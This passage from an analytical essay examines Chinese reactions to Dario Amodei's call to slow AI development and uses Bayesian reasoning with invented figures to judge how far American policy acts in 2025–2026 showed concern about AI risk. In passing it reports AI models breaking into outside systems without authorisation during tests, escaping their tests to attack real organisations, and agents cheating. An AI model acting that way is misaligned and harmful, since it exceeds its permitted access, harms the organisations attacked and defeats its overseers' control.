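The problem for Beijing is that China would slow down first, because it could not get the chips, and American companies would then decide how to use the extra time. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, asked, if Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei could coherently reply that nobody can slow down safely while a rival is close behind, but that argument gives China little reason to help.

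Reports differ about which ministry answered him. The table draws on ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report; Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026); and Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026).

| Who | When (September 2026) | Subject | Message |
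|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce ministry | A few days before the essay | American accusations of distillation | The claims are groundless, and Washington wants a "monopoly of the AI industry" |
| Minister of state security | Weekend of 12–13 September | AI risks in general | AI poses six main risks, including to the political regime; China should speed up its system for managing them |
| Global Times editorial | 13 September | Amodei's essay | The essay is a "Cold War playbook" for containing China |
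| Foreign ministry | 14 September | A question about the essay | "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" disrupt global governance |

China's commerce ministry issued a statement responding to the American government just after the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, wrote that the ministry had attacked Amodei's essay and treated a personal blog post as though it were White House policy, but the Global Times article that Stan cites dates the statement to before the essay. The two disputes are easy to confuse because Amodei raised distillation too.

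The correction makes the official response to Amodei look milder. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a reporter's question with a general appeal for all parties to work together. The Cold War phrase came from a nationalistic state newspaper, and no ministry is on record as using it.

### How Global Times experts explained American motives

Global Times also interviewed three specialists about the essay. Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications commentator, called it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, who had taken a practical view of cooperation in May, said that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, argued that companies gain by making AI sound dangerous, because governments then treat the companies as "strategic infrastructure"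 and investors value them more highly. Liu added that people should still take the long-term risks seriously.

One of Xiao's statements was about governments and the other about a company, so they do not show that her opinion of Washington had worsened. The commercial suspicion also existed outside China. The newspaper quoted the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. Chinese specialists already knew that Anthropic supported chip controls. In May, Fudan's researchers had listed an Anthropic paper among the domestic pressures on Washington to tighten the controls.

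Two days later, the newspaper extended its criticism to both sides of the American debate over slowing AI development. By then, American officials were rejecting any slowdown, and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. In Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Chinese experts argued that both sides wanted the same thing. The telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua said that countries that find it harder to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down. Li Yong, a trade researcher, described talk of runaway AI as a story that owners of capital tell to protect their interests.

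This is partly true, because both camps did say they wanted to stay ahead of China. But on this reasoning Americans cannot show that they are worried about AI, because a call for a slowdown is taken as an attempt to contain China and a refusal as a defence of American hegemony. Amodei made this argument easier to make by putting safety and containment in one document, much as Biden's officials had combined safety talks with chip controls.

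Xin Qiang of Fudan's Center for American Studies gave a more careful reading in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Xin thought that fear of being overtaken was increasingly shaping US policy, and that safety and long-term risks were "in danger of being pushed aside". On this view, some Americans may be sincerely concerned about safety, but that fear might keep their government from acting on it. Xin's view also fits Trump's remarks the day before, when he compared critics of AI to "very negative forces" who warned of things that would not happen.

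All these quotations come from a newspaper that chose whom to interview and publishes in English for foreigners. They show what the Chinese state was content for those readers to see in the two weeks before a summit, but they are weaker evidence of what the experts would have said in private.

### Scepticism outside the official response

Outside the ministries and state newspapers, Zhuang and Sheehan found that much of the coverage in Chinese technology and business media was fairly factual and followed the positions of American executives. Many Chinese specialists were sceptical of a slowdown, some because they distrusted Amodei's motives and others because they doubted its feasibility. Many Americans shared both doubts, and neither amounts to a refusal to slow down.

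The study also reports private conversations in which influential people in Chinese AI policy expressed growing concern about frontier risks and some interest in slowing development in response. It does not give the number of people involved, and it stresses that the wider community is "in no way embracing pacing". The conversations are still valuable because the speakers were not making published statements for a foreign audience, although they knew they were talking to researchers from an American think tank.

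The paper attributes the official anger to how the proposal was presented: when someone combines a technology proposal with an attack on the Communist Party, the Party will respond to the attack. Officials' silence in June and July supports this explanation, because they ignored the idea of a slowdown until it came with chip controls. The comparison is imperfect, since Amodei's essay drew much more attention than the earlier statements. It also appeared days after the distillation accusations and less than two weeks before Xi's visit, when the foreign ministry would have had to answer questions about it anyway. But if Beijing had objected mainly to slowing down, its editorials would probably have attacked that idea. Instead, they touched on it only briefly and dealt mostly with how Amodei wrote about China.

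A later proposal to slow development, with the same requirements for both countries and no provisions on chips, would be a rough test of whether Chinese officials object to the slowdown itself or only to its terms.

### American signals or the technology itself

Chinese concern about catastrophic risk seems to have risen in 2026, judging by the private conversations in the Carnegie study and the state security minister's essay, though the minister's worry about the regime is partly about political control. Washington's alarm over Mythos, followed by the June executive order on testing, might have contributed by persuading Chinese officials that the danger was real. Alternatively, Washington's neglect of safety might have persuaded them that nobody was supervising the most advanced developers.

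The experts themselves mostly pointed to the technology. CICIR cited Mythos and the International AI Safety Report. The Fudan researchers cited Mythos and OpenAI's work on cyber defence, and argued that AI capabilities were spreading faster than governments could write rules. Even Chen's article, which is hostile to American policy, lists Anthropic's disclosure that its models had entered outside systems without authorisation in four tests, and OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for hacking. In China, the Moonshot model behaved similarly that summer. Trump, meanwhile, kept saying that the fears were exaggerated, so following his lead would have made Chinese experts less worried.

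The two explanations overlap, however, because most of this information came from American companies. Their disclosures are fairly credible because a company that admits its models broke into other organisations' systems risks lawsuits and regulation. That is a lot to risk for publicity, although Liu's point about investors means the company may have less to lose than it seems. Chinese readers could therefore distrust Amodei's policy advice and still believe his company's incident reports.

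There is less evidence that American neglect raised Chinese concern. Xin's comment comes closest, since he feared that a winner-takes-all approach would leave the major powers without basic safeguards. But Chinese leaders were already giving such warnings in 2025, well before Mythos, so part of what looks like a response to the events of 2026 is a continuation of earlier concern.

In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an article on an "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI systems able to improve AI could set off very rapid progress. Officials read *Qiushi* for guidance on Party thinking, so an article there probably has more influence within China than an interview in the Global Times, although a single article does not commit the leadership to a policy. A government that expects an intelligence explosion may want strict controls and an agreement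 with its rival before one begins, but it could just as well speed up, believing that the first country to get there will have a lead nobody can overcome. Beijing's choice will depend partly on whether it believes that Washington would ever hold back.

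## How far the American acts justified a lower estimate of concern

Foreign observers had good reason in 2025 to lower their estimate of American concern about catastrophic risk, though probably not by as much as four successive acts seemed to justify. A Republican government that distrusted the United Nations and feared China might have done much the same even if it was worried about such risk. Better evidence of how worried the government was came from a safeguard that imposed little burden but that Trump did not replace, and from a few remarks that officials had no need to make.

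### How much one act can reveal

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a government is concerned (C) and sees it commit some act (A). The observer needs an earlier estimate, called the prior, and two judgments: how likely the act was if the government was concerned, and how likely it was if not. Bayes' rule combines them:

*P*(C | A) = *P*(A | C) × *P*(C) / [*P*(A | C) × *P*(C) + *P*(A | not C) × *P*(not C)]

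In words, the new estimate is the share of concerned governments among all the governments that would have acted this way.

This example uses invented figures to show how the revocation of Biden's order could lower an observer's estimate of concern. The observer imagines 100 possible American governments, 50 of them concerned, and thinks that 30% of the concerned ones and 90% of the unconcerned ones would revoke the order. That makes 15 concerned governments and 45 unconcerned ones that revoke it. The concerned ones are 15 of 60, so the estimate falls from 50% to 25%.

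Another observer thinks that almost any Republican president would have revoked the order, and puts the chance at 80% for a concerned government and 95% for an unconcerned one. On these figures, the revocation lowers the observer's estimate of concern from 50% to about 46%. This second pair of figures seems closer to the truth, because the party's platform had promised the revocation before the election. An act that was so widely expected can't move the estimate much. If Trump had kept the order, however, the same observer's estimate would have risen to 80%, because a concerned government was four times as likely as an unconcerned one to keep it (20% against 5%).

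The size of the drop also depends on the starting estimate. With the harsher figures of 30% and 90%, an ally's estimate would fall 23 points, from 80% to 57%, while a sceptic's would fall only 12, from 20% to about 8%. Chinese writers who already saw American safety policy as containment therefore had less to revise than British officials did.

### The four acts compared

*The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* (Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, 2022) offers a theory of which domestic choices foreigners should learn from. Its opening example is Ronald Reagan's firing of 11,345 striking air traffic controllers in 1981, which reportedly impressed Soviet officials. In this theory, a domestic choice reveals more when its drawbacks resemble those of the foreign decision that observers want to predict, and when it matters a great deal to the leader, who is then too busy with the problem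 to act for show. The paper studies resolve, meaning willingness to fight, but the same reasoning should apply to safety.

The revocation meets only one of these conditions. A reporting duty burdens companies in much the same way as an international agreement on AI would. But the order was one of 78 items that Trump revoked together, and nothing suggests that its safety provisions mattered much to the decision.

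The table applies Bayes' rule to each of the four acts and, separately, to some of the choices that went with them. All the figures are invented, and each row starts from a prior of 50%.

| What Washington did | Probability if concerned | Probability if unconcerned | New estimate of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoked Biden's order | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| Did not replace its reporting duty | 45% | 90% | 33% |
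| Refused to sign the Paris statement | 80% | 85% | 48% |
| Renamed the AISI and rewrote its tasks | 50% | 70% | 42% |
| Kept the institute's tests for misuse | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Opposed global governance of AI | 75% | 90% | 45% |
| Dismissed "so-called existential risk" at the UN | 15% | 50% | 23% |

The US refusal to sign the Paris statement and its opposition to global governance of AI barely justify a lower estimate of its concern, since a government worried about AI safety could easily have rejected both that text and a larger role for the United Nations.

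The renaming is harder to score. China Focus argues that "safety" implies a shared vulnerability, whereas "security" implies an advantage to be maximised, and that the renaming of safety bodies was therefore a real change of direction. The argument fits the American case awkwardly because Britain chose "security", while Lutnick chose "standards" and "innovation", which imply even less about danger. But those words may have helped the institute survive, so the table gives a 50% chance that a concerned government would have renamed it.

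Kratsios's remark at the Security Council lowered the estimate of concern the most in this comparison, because he could have rejected international control without giving an opinion on existential risk. The 15% figure allows for a government that worries about engineered pathogens and hacking but regards human extinction as fantasy. The figure should be even lower for a government that feared losing control of AI.

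### Why the acts do not add up

An observer can apply Bayes' rule to the four acts one after another only if, once the observer knows whether the government is concerned, each act makes the others no more likely. In that case, if each act were three times as likely from an unconcerned government, as in the 30% and 90% example, the odds of concern would fall from 1:1 to 1:81, and the estimate from 50% to about 1%. If the acts do make one another more likely, they are weaker evidence than four independent acts, just as four newspapers reprinting one agency report are weaker evidence than four separate reports.

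Trump made "global AI dominance" national policy within three days of taking office, and the officials who spoke in Paris, renamed the institute and went to the United Nations were all carrying out that policy. The White House presents even the security part of its Action Plan as one of three pillars of a "roadmap to win the race". Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, describes the underlying change. Biden's officials saw AI as a race that a country could lead but not necessarily win, so it made sense to work on the dangers along the way, while Trump's officials think the race can be won.

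Suppose (again with invented figures) that every unconcerned administration would adopt this "race policy", as would a quarter of concerned ones. An administration with the policy has a 90% chance of carrying out each of the four acts, and one without it has a 10% chance. The probability of the first act is then 30% from a concerned administration and 90% from an unconcerned one, as before, and the estimate of concern falls to 25%. After all four acts, it is 20%. The last three acts together lower the estimate by only five points because the first had already made the race policy very likely.

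On these assumptions, the estimate will never fall below 20%, however many more acts of the same kind follow. That minimum depends on the share of concerned governments that would adopt the race policy. If the share is 60% instead of 25%, the minimum rises to 37.5%. So observers who disagreed about American concern in 2025 needed to ask how often a government that feared AI would race anyway, since they would have gained little by counting further acts.

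The American acts were not entirely uniform. The AI race policy did not require Kratsios to mention existential risk or Lutnick to keep the misuse tests, so these choices provide some separate evidence about the level of American concern.

### Racing out of fear

A government may deregulate because it fears a rival more than an accident. Some of the people most worried about AI have described such a strategy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a scenario in which the American government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. The paper was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe by default, and the scenario is based partly on stories told by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse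 as low, because few people would have access to the technology, but the risks of loss of control and of war as high. They consider the scenario unacceptably dangerous, yet they take it seriously enough to list what would have to go right.

Racing to develop AI can look like the cautious choice. Suppose, to use invented figures, that American officials put the chance of catastrophe at 5% if the United States develops AI carefully and finishes first, 10% if it rushes and finishes first, and 25% if China finishes first. They expect the United States to finish first 40% of the time if it is careful and 80% if it rushes. The total risk is then 17% if it is careful (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 25) and 13% if it rushes (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 25), so officials who believed these figures would deregulate out of fear of catastrophe.

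This result assumes that China does not react. If an American rush makes both countries more careless, so that the chance of catastrophe is 15% if America wins and 40% if China wins, the overall risk from rushing is 20%, and being careful is again safer. A sincerely worried government can therefore increase the danger if it misjudges how its rival will react.

Vance gave some support to this account in a May 2025 interview. Asked whether the United States would pause if AI were escaping human control, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. His answer suggested more concern than anything in his Paris speech, since he didn't dismiss the premise. Catholic World Report's *In new interview JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views* (2025) adds that he discussed AI's drawbacks as well as its benefits and looked to Pope Leo for moral guidance on them,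 saying that the American government was not equipped to provide it.

But although fear of a rival explains why Trump would refuse to slow American companies down, it does not explain why he would drop a reporting duty that placed little burden on them. Biden had combined that duty with chip controls, so a government can clearly compete with a rival while still requiring light precautions.

The chip sales of 2025 also fit this explanation poorly. A government racing out of fear of Chinese AI should be reluctant to sell China the hardware, yet the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales in return for a share of the revenue. Werbach thinks this was consistent with the administration's wider view that one country's technology will eventually run the world, which makes even Chinese customers worth having because they become dependent on American suppliers. He quotes the White House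 adviser Sriram Krishnan, who described the aim as "maximizing tokens inferenced by American models running on American hardware" worldwide (tokens are the small units of text that a model processes). That aim is about market share, with leverage as a hoped-for benefit. The Action Plan does contain measures that a government afraid of Chinese AI would want, such as checking the location of exported chips and having the intelligence agencies collect information on foreign frontier projects (White House, 2025). Fear of China was probably real, but it competed with the administration's wish to sell American technology.

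### Continued testing and the silence on loss of control

A second objection is that the government went on testing whether models could help with biological weapons and hacking. Some specialists with no reason to play down the dangers were reassured at the time. Peter Wildeford, who had strongly criticized the Paris statement, welcomed the Action Plan in IAPS's *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*, saying the administration was "taking AI security and reliability seriously". LawAI thought giving the government the staff and powers to guard against these weapons should be a bipartisan priority, and commended the plan for addressing it.

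The plan also includes measures that the administration would have had little reason to propose if it thought AI harmless. In a passage on emergencies, which covers accidents of a sort, the White House called for planning so that "if systems fail" the damage to critical services is small, and told agencies to add AI to the playbooks they use for cyber incidents. It also wanted a centre for sharing warnings about AI security among operators of critical infrastructure.

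The objection refutes the claim that Washington stopped caring about all catastrophic risk, but it does much less to show that Washington was concerned about loss of control. The plan's section on frontier risks leaves out systems that act against their operators' intentions, and the plan justifies research on control by military needs. Werbach more generously writes that safety work narrowed to cybersecurity and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend). CAISI's study of cheating agents fits that description, but Lutnick's list of tasks does not.

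The omission of loss of control from the American acts is evidence of lower concern only if a concerned government would have mentioned it, and it might not have. Biden's own testing taskforce left loss of control off its list of subjects, and under Trump an official who wanted money for such work would have been wise to call it reliability. The omissions are also not independent of one another, since a single decision about vocabulary could explain all of them. However, the Trump administration dropped language about human control that it had inherited from Biden's order and the Bletchley Declaration.

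American concern about misuse and about loss of control should therefore be estimated separately. By the end of 2025, an observer who started at 50% on both might reasonably have stayed near 50% on misuse, because the continued tests and the plan's rules on synthetic DNA offset the lost reporting duty. The same observer could easily have defended an estimate of 20% or 25% on loss of control. Much of the disagreement over whether Washington was "serious about AI safety" probably arose because some people were judging its concern about misuse and others its concern about loss of control.

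### Whether there was much concern to lose

The Biden order took little political effort to issue and was easy to revoke. One objection is that if the order was weak evidence of concern in 2023, revoking it can't be strong evidence of indifference in 2025, and observers who felt a great loss had overrated the order.

An observer whose estimate had risen to 80% because of an executive order and a declaration at Bletchley had been too generous, and some of the later fall was a correction. But reversing an act can be more informative than the act itself. Biden's officials could have issued the order to please voters who distrusted technology companies, so issuing it proved little. The failure to replace it is hard to excuse, because the order imposed little burden and a government has fewer reasons to drop such a safeguard than a burdensome one.

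### A lesson about Trump or about the United States

Foreigners' estimates of American concern could recover when Trump leaves office if the retreat was evidence only about him, but a new president would face the same distrust if it was evidence about the reliability of any American promise.

Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018), in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, tested how people divide such lessons between leaders and countries. They asked 1,804 Americans recruited online about a dispute between two unnamed countries. On average, respondents put the chance that one of the countries would stand firm at 80% if it had done so in earlier disputes and 35% if it had backed down. The country's record still raised the estimate by 35 points when a different leader had made the earlier decisions. When the same leader was still in charge, the effect was 24 points larger if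 that leader had complete control of foreign policy and 16 points larger if the leader had very little. In a more realistic scenario about Iran, these additional effects were 11 and 5 points.

People blame or credit both the leader and the state, and the leader's share grows with the leader's power over the decision. Lupton's *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) puts more weight on leaders, arguing that they earn reputations separate from those of their predecessors and their states. American AI policy is close to being under the president's personal control, because one president made the main rules by executive order and the next removed them the same way. By the logic of Renshon and colleagues, foreigners should have attributed the concern of 2023 largely to Biden and the apparent lack of it in 2025 largely to Trump. McGillivray and Smith (2000) argue that focusing punishment on a leader helps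 countries restore cooperation once that leader has gone.

Reliability is a separate question from concern. *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (Myrick, 2026) explains that polarised parties push presidents towards executive agreements and non-binding commitments, which need no supermajority in the Senate and are easier to leave. During the nuclear talks with Iran, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Iranian leaders that a later Republican president could easily reverse any deal with Barack Obama, and Trump did withdraw from the deal. The 2024 Republican platform served as much the same warning to Beijing and London about AI, though neither received such a letter. In Democracy Works' *How America's political divides affect foreign policy* (2026), Myrick says that these swings make the United States less reliable as an ally and less credible as an adversary.

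Foreign publics seem to think similarly. In *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025) asked about 6,100 people in Australia, Britain, India, Israel and the United States to imagine an American government in 2028. The president's party made no clear difference to their confidence in American nuclear promises. A highly polarised public lowered the share who thought America would keep its promise to protect allies by 5.3 percentage points, and a very partisan president lowered it by 4. General favourability fell much more, by 17.6 and 14.6 points respectively. Sukin states the practical conclusion in the title of a later article, *After Trump, Partisanship Will Still Undermine U.S. Credibility* (2026).

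None of these studies is about AI, and most of the respondents were ordinary citizens, not officials. But they suggest separating estimates of American concern from confidence that American policy will last. Concern is a belief held by the people in office, so an estimate of it should change when the officeholders change. Confidence that policy will last is a judgment about the country, and electing a worried president would not be enough to restore it.

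Partners may also learn more from a withdrawal than bystanders do. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt, 2023) compared countries' behaviour before and after a state left a multilateral treaty. The remaining members then ratified 7–8% fewer treaties with the state that had left, while countries outside the treaty did not react. The United States broke no treaty on AI, so the comparison is loose. It implies that the British and Singaporean testers who had worked with American colleagues had more reason to resent the retreat than China, which had never belonged to the network, though the testers showed little sign of it.

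### The return of 2026

Evidence of concern in 2026 does not show that the low estimates of 2025 were wrong. Governments change their minds, and Anthropic's Mythos gave American officials new reasons to worry about hacking. An observer could have been right to estimate 25% in 2025 and 70% in 2026.

On misuse, the strongest new evidence was the order that led Anthropic to shut down two models in June. Suppose an observer thought it 50% likely that the government feared AI-assisted attacks, and gave such a drastic order a 15% chance if it did and a 3% chance if it did not. The order would raise the observer's estimate to 83%. An observer who suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic might raise the 3% to 8%, and would then end at 65%. Learning that officials had also asked OpenAI to restrict a model should move that observer part of the way back toward 83%. In Goldfien and colleagues'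 terms, the order was a much more revealing domestic choice than the revocation, because its burdens resembled those of an international limit on AI and the White House could hardly have issued it without deliberation.

The evidence on loss of control was different. When models escaped their tests that summer and broke into real organisations, drafting choices could no longer explain silence, because there was now an event to respond to. Trump called for self-policing. If that response was 25% likely from a president who feared losing control of AI and 75% likely from one who didn't, a 20% estimate that he had this fear falls to about 8%. He later demanded that developers report security incidents. If that was 40% likely from a president with the fear and 20% likely from one without it, the estimate rises to about 14%. These figures are invented too, but it is hard to find plausible ones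 that make the 2026 return look like renewed concern about both dangers.

The return did little to repair the American reputation for reliability, and may have harmed it. Foreigners could no longer attribute the swings to changes of president, because the same president who had revoked one order on frontier models signed another within 17 months, and his administration blocked British testers and readmitted them within weeks. The new measures were an executive order, voluntary agreements with companies and a promise to talk to China, all as easy to undo as the old ones. The House science committee's vote to write CAISI into law suggested that a more durable commitment was possible. A president cannot repeal a statute alone, so if Congress passed one, foreign governments would have evidence of the country's commitment as well as that of its current leaders.
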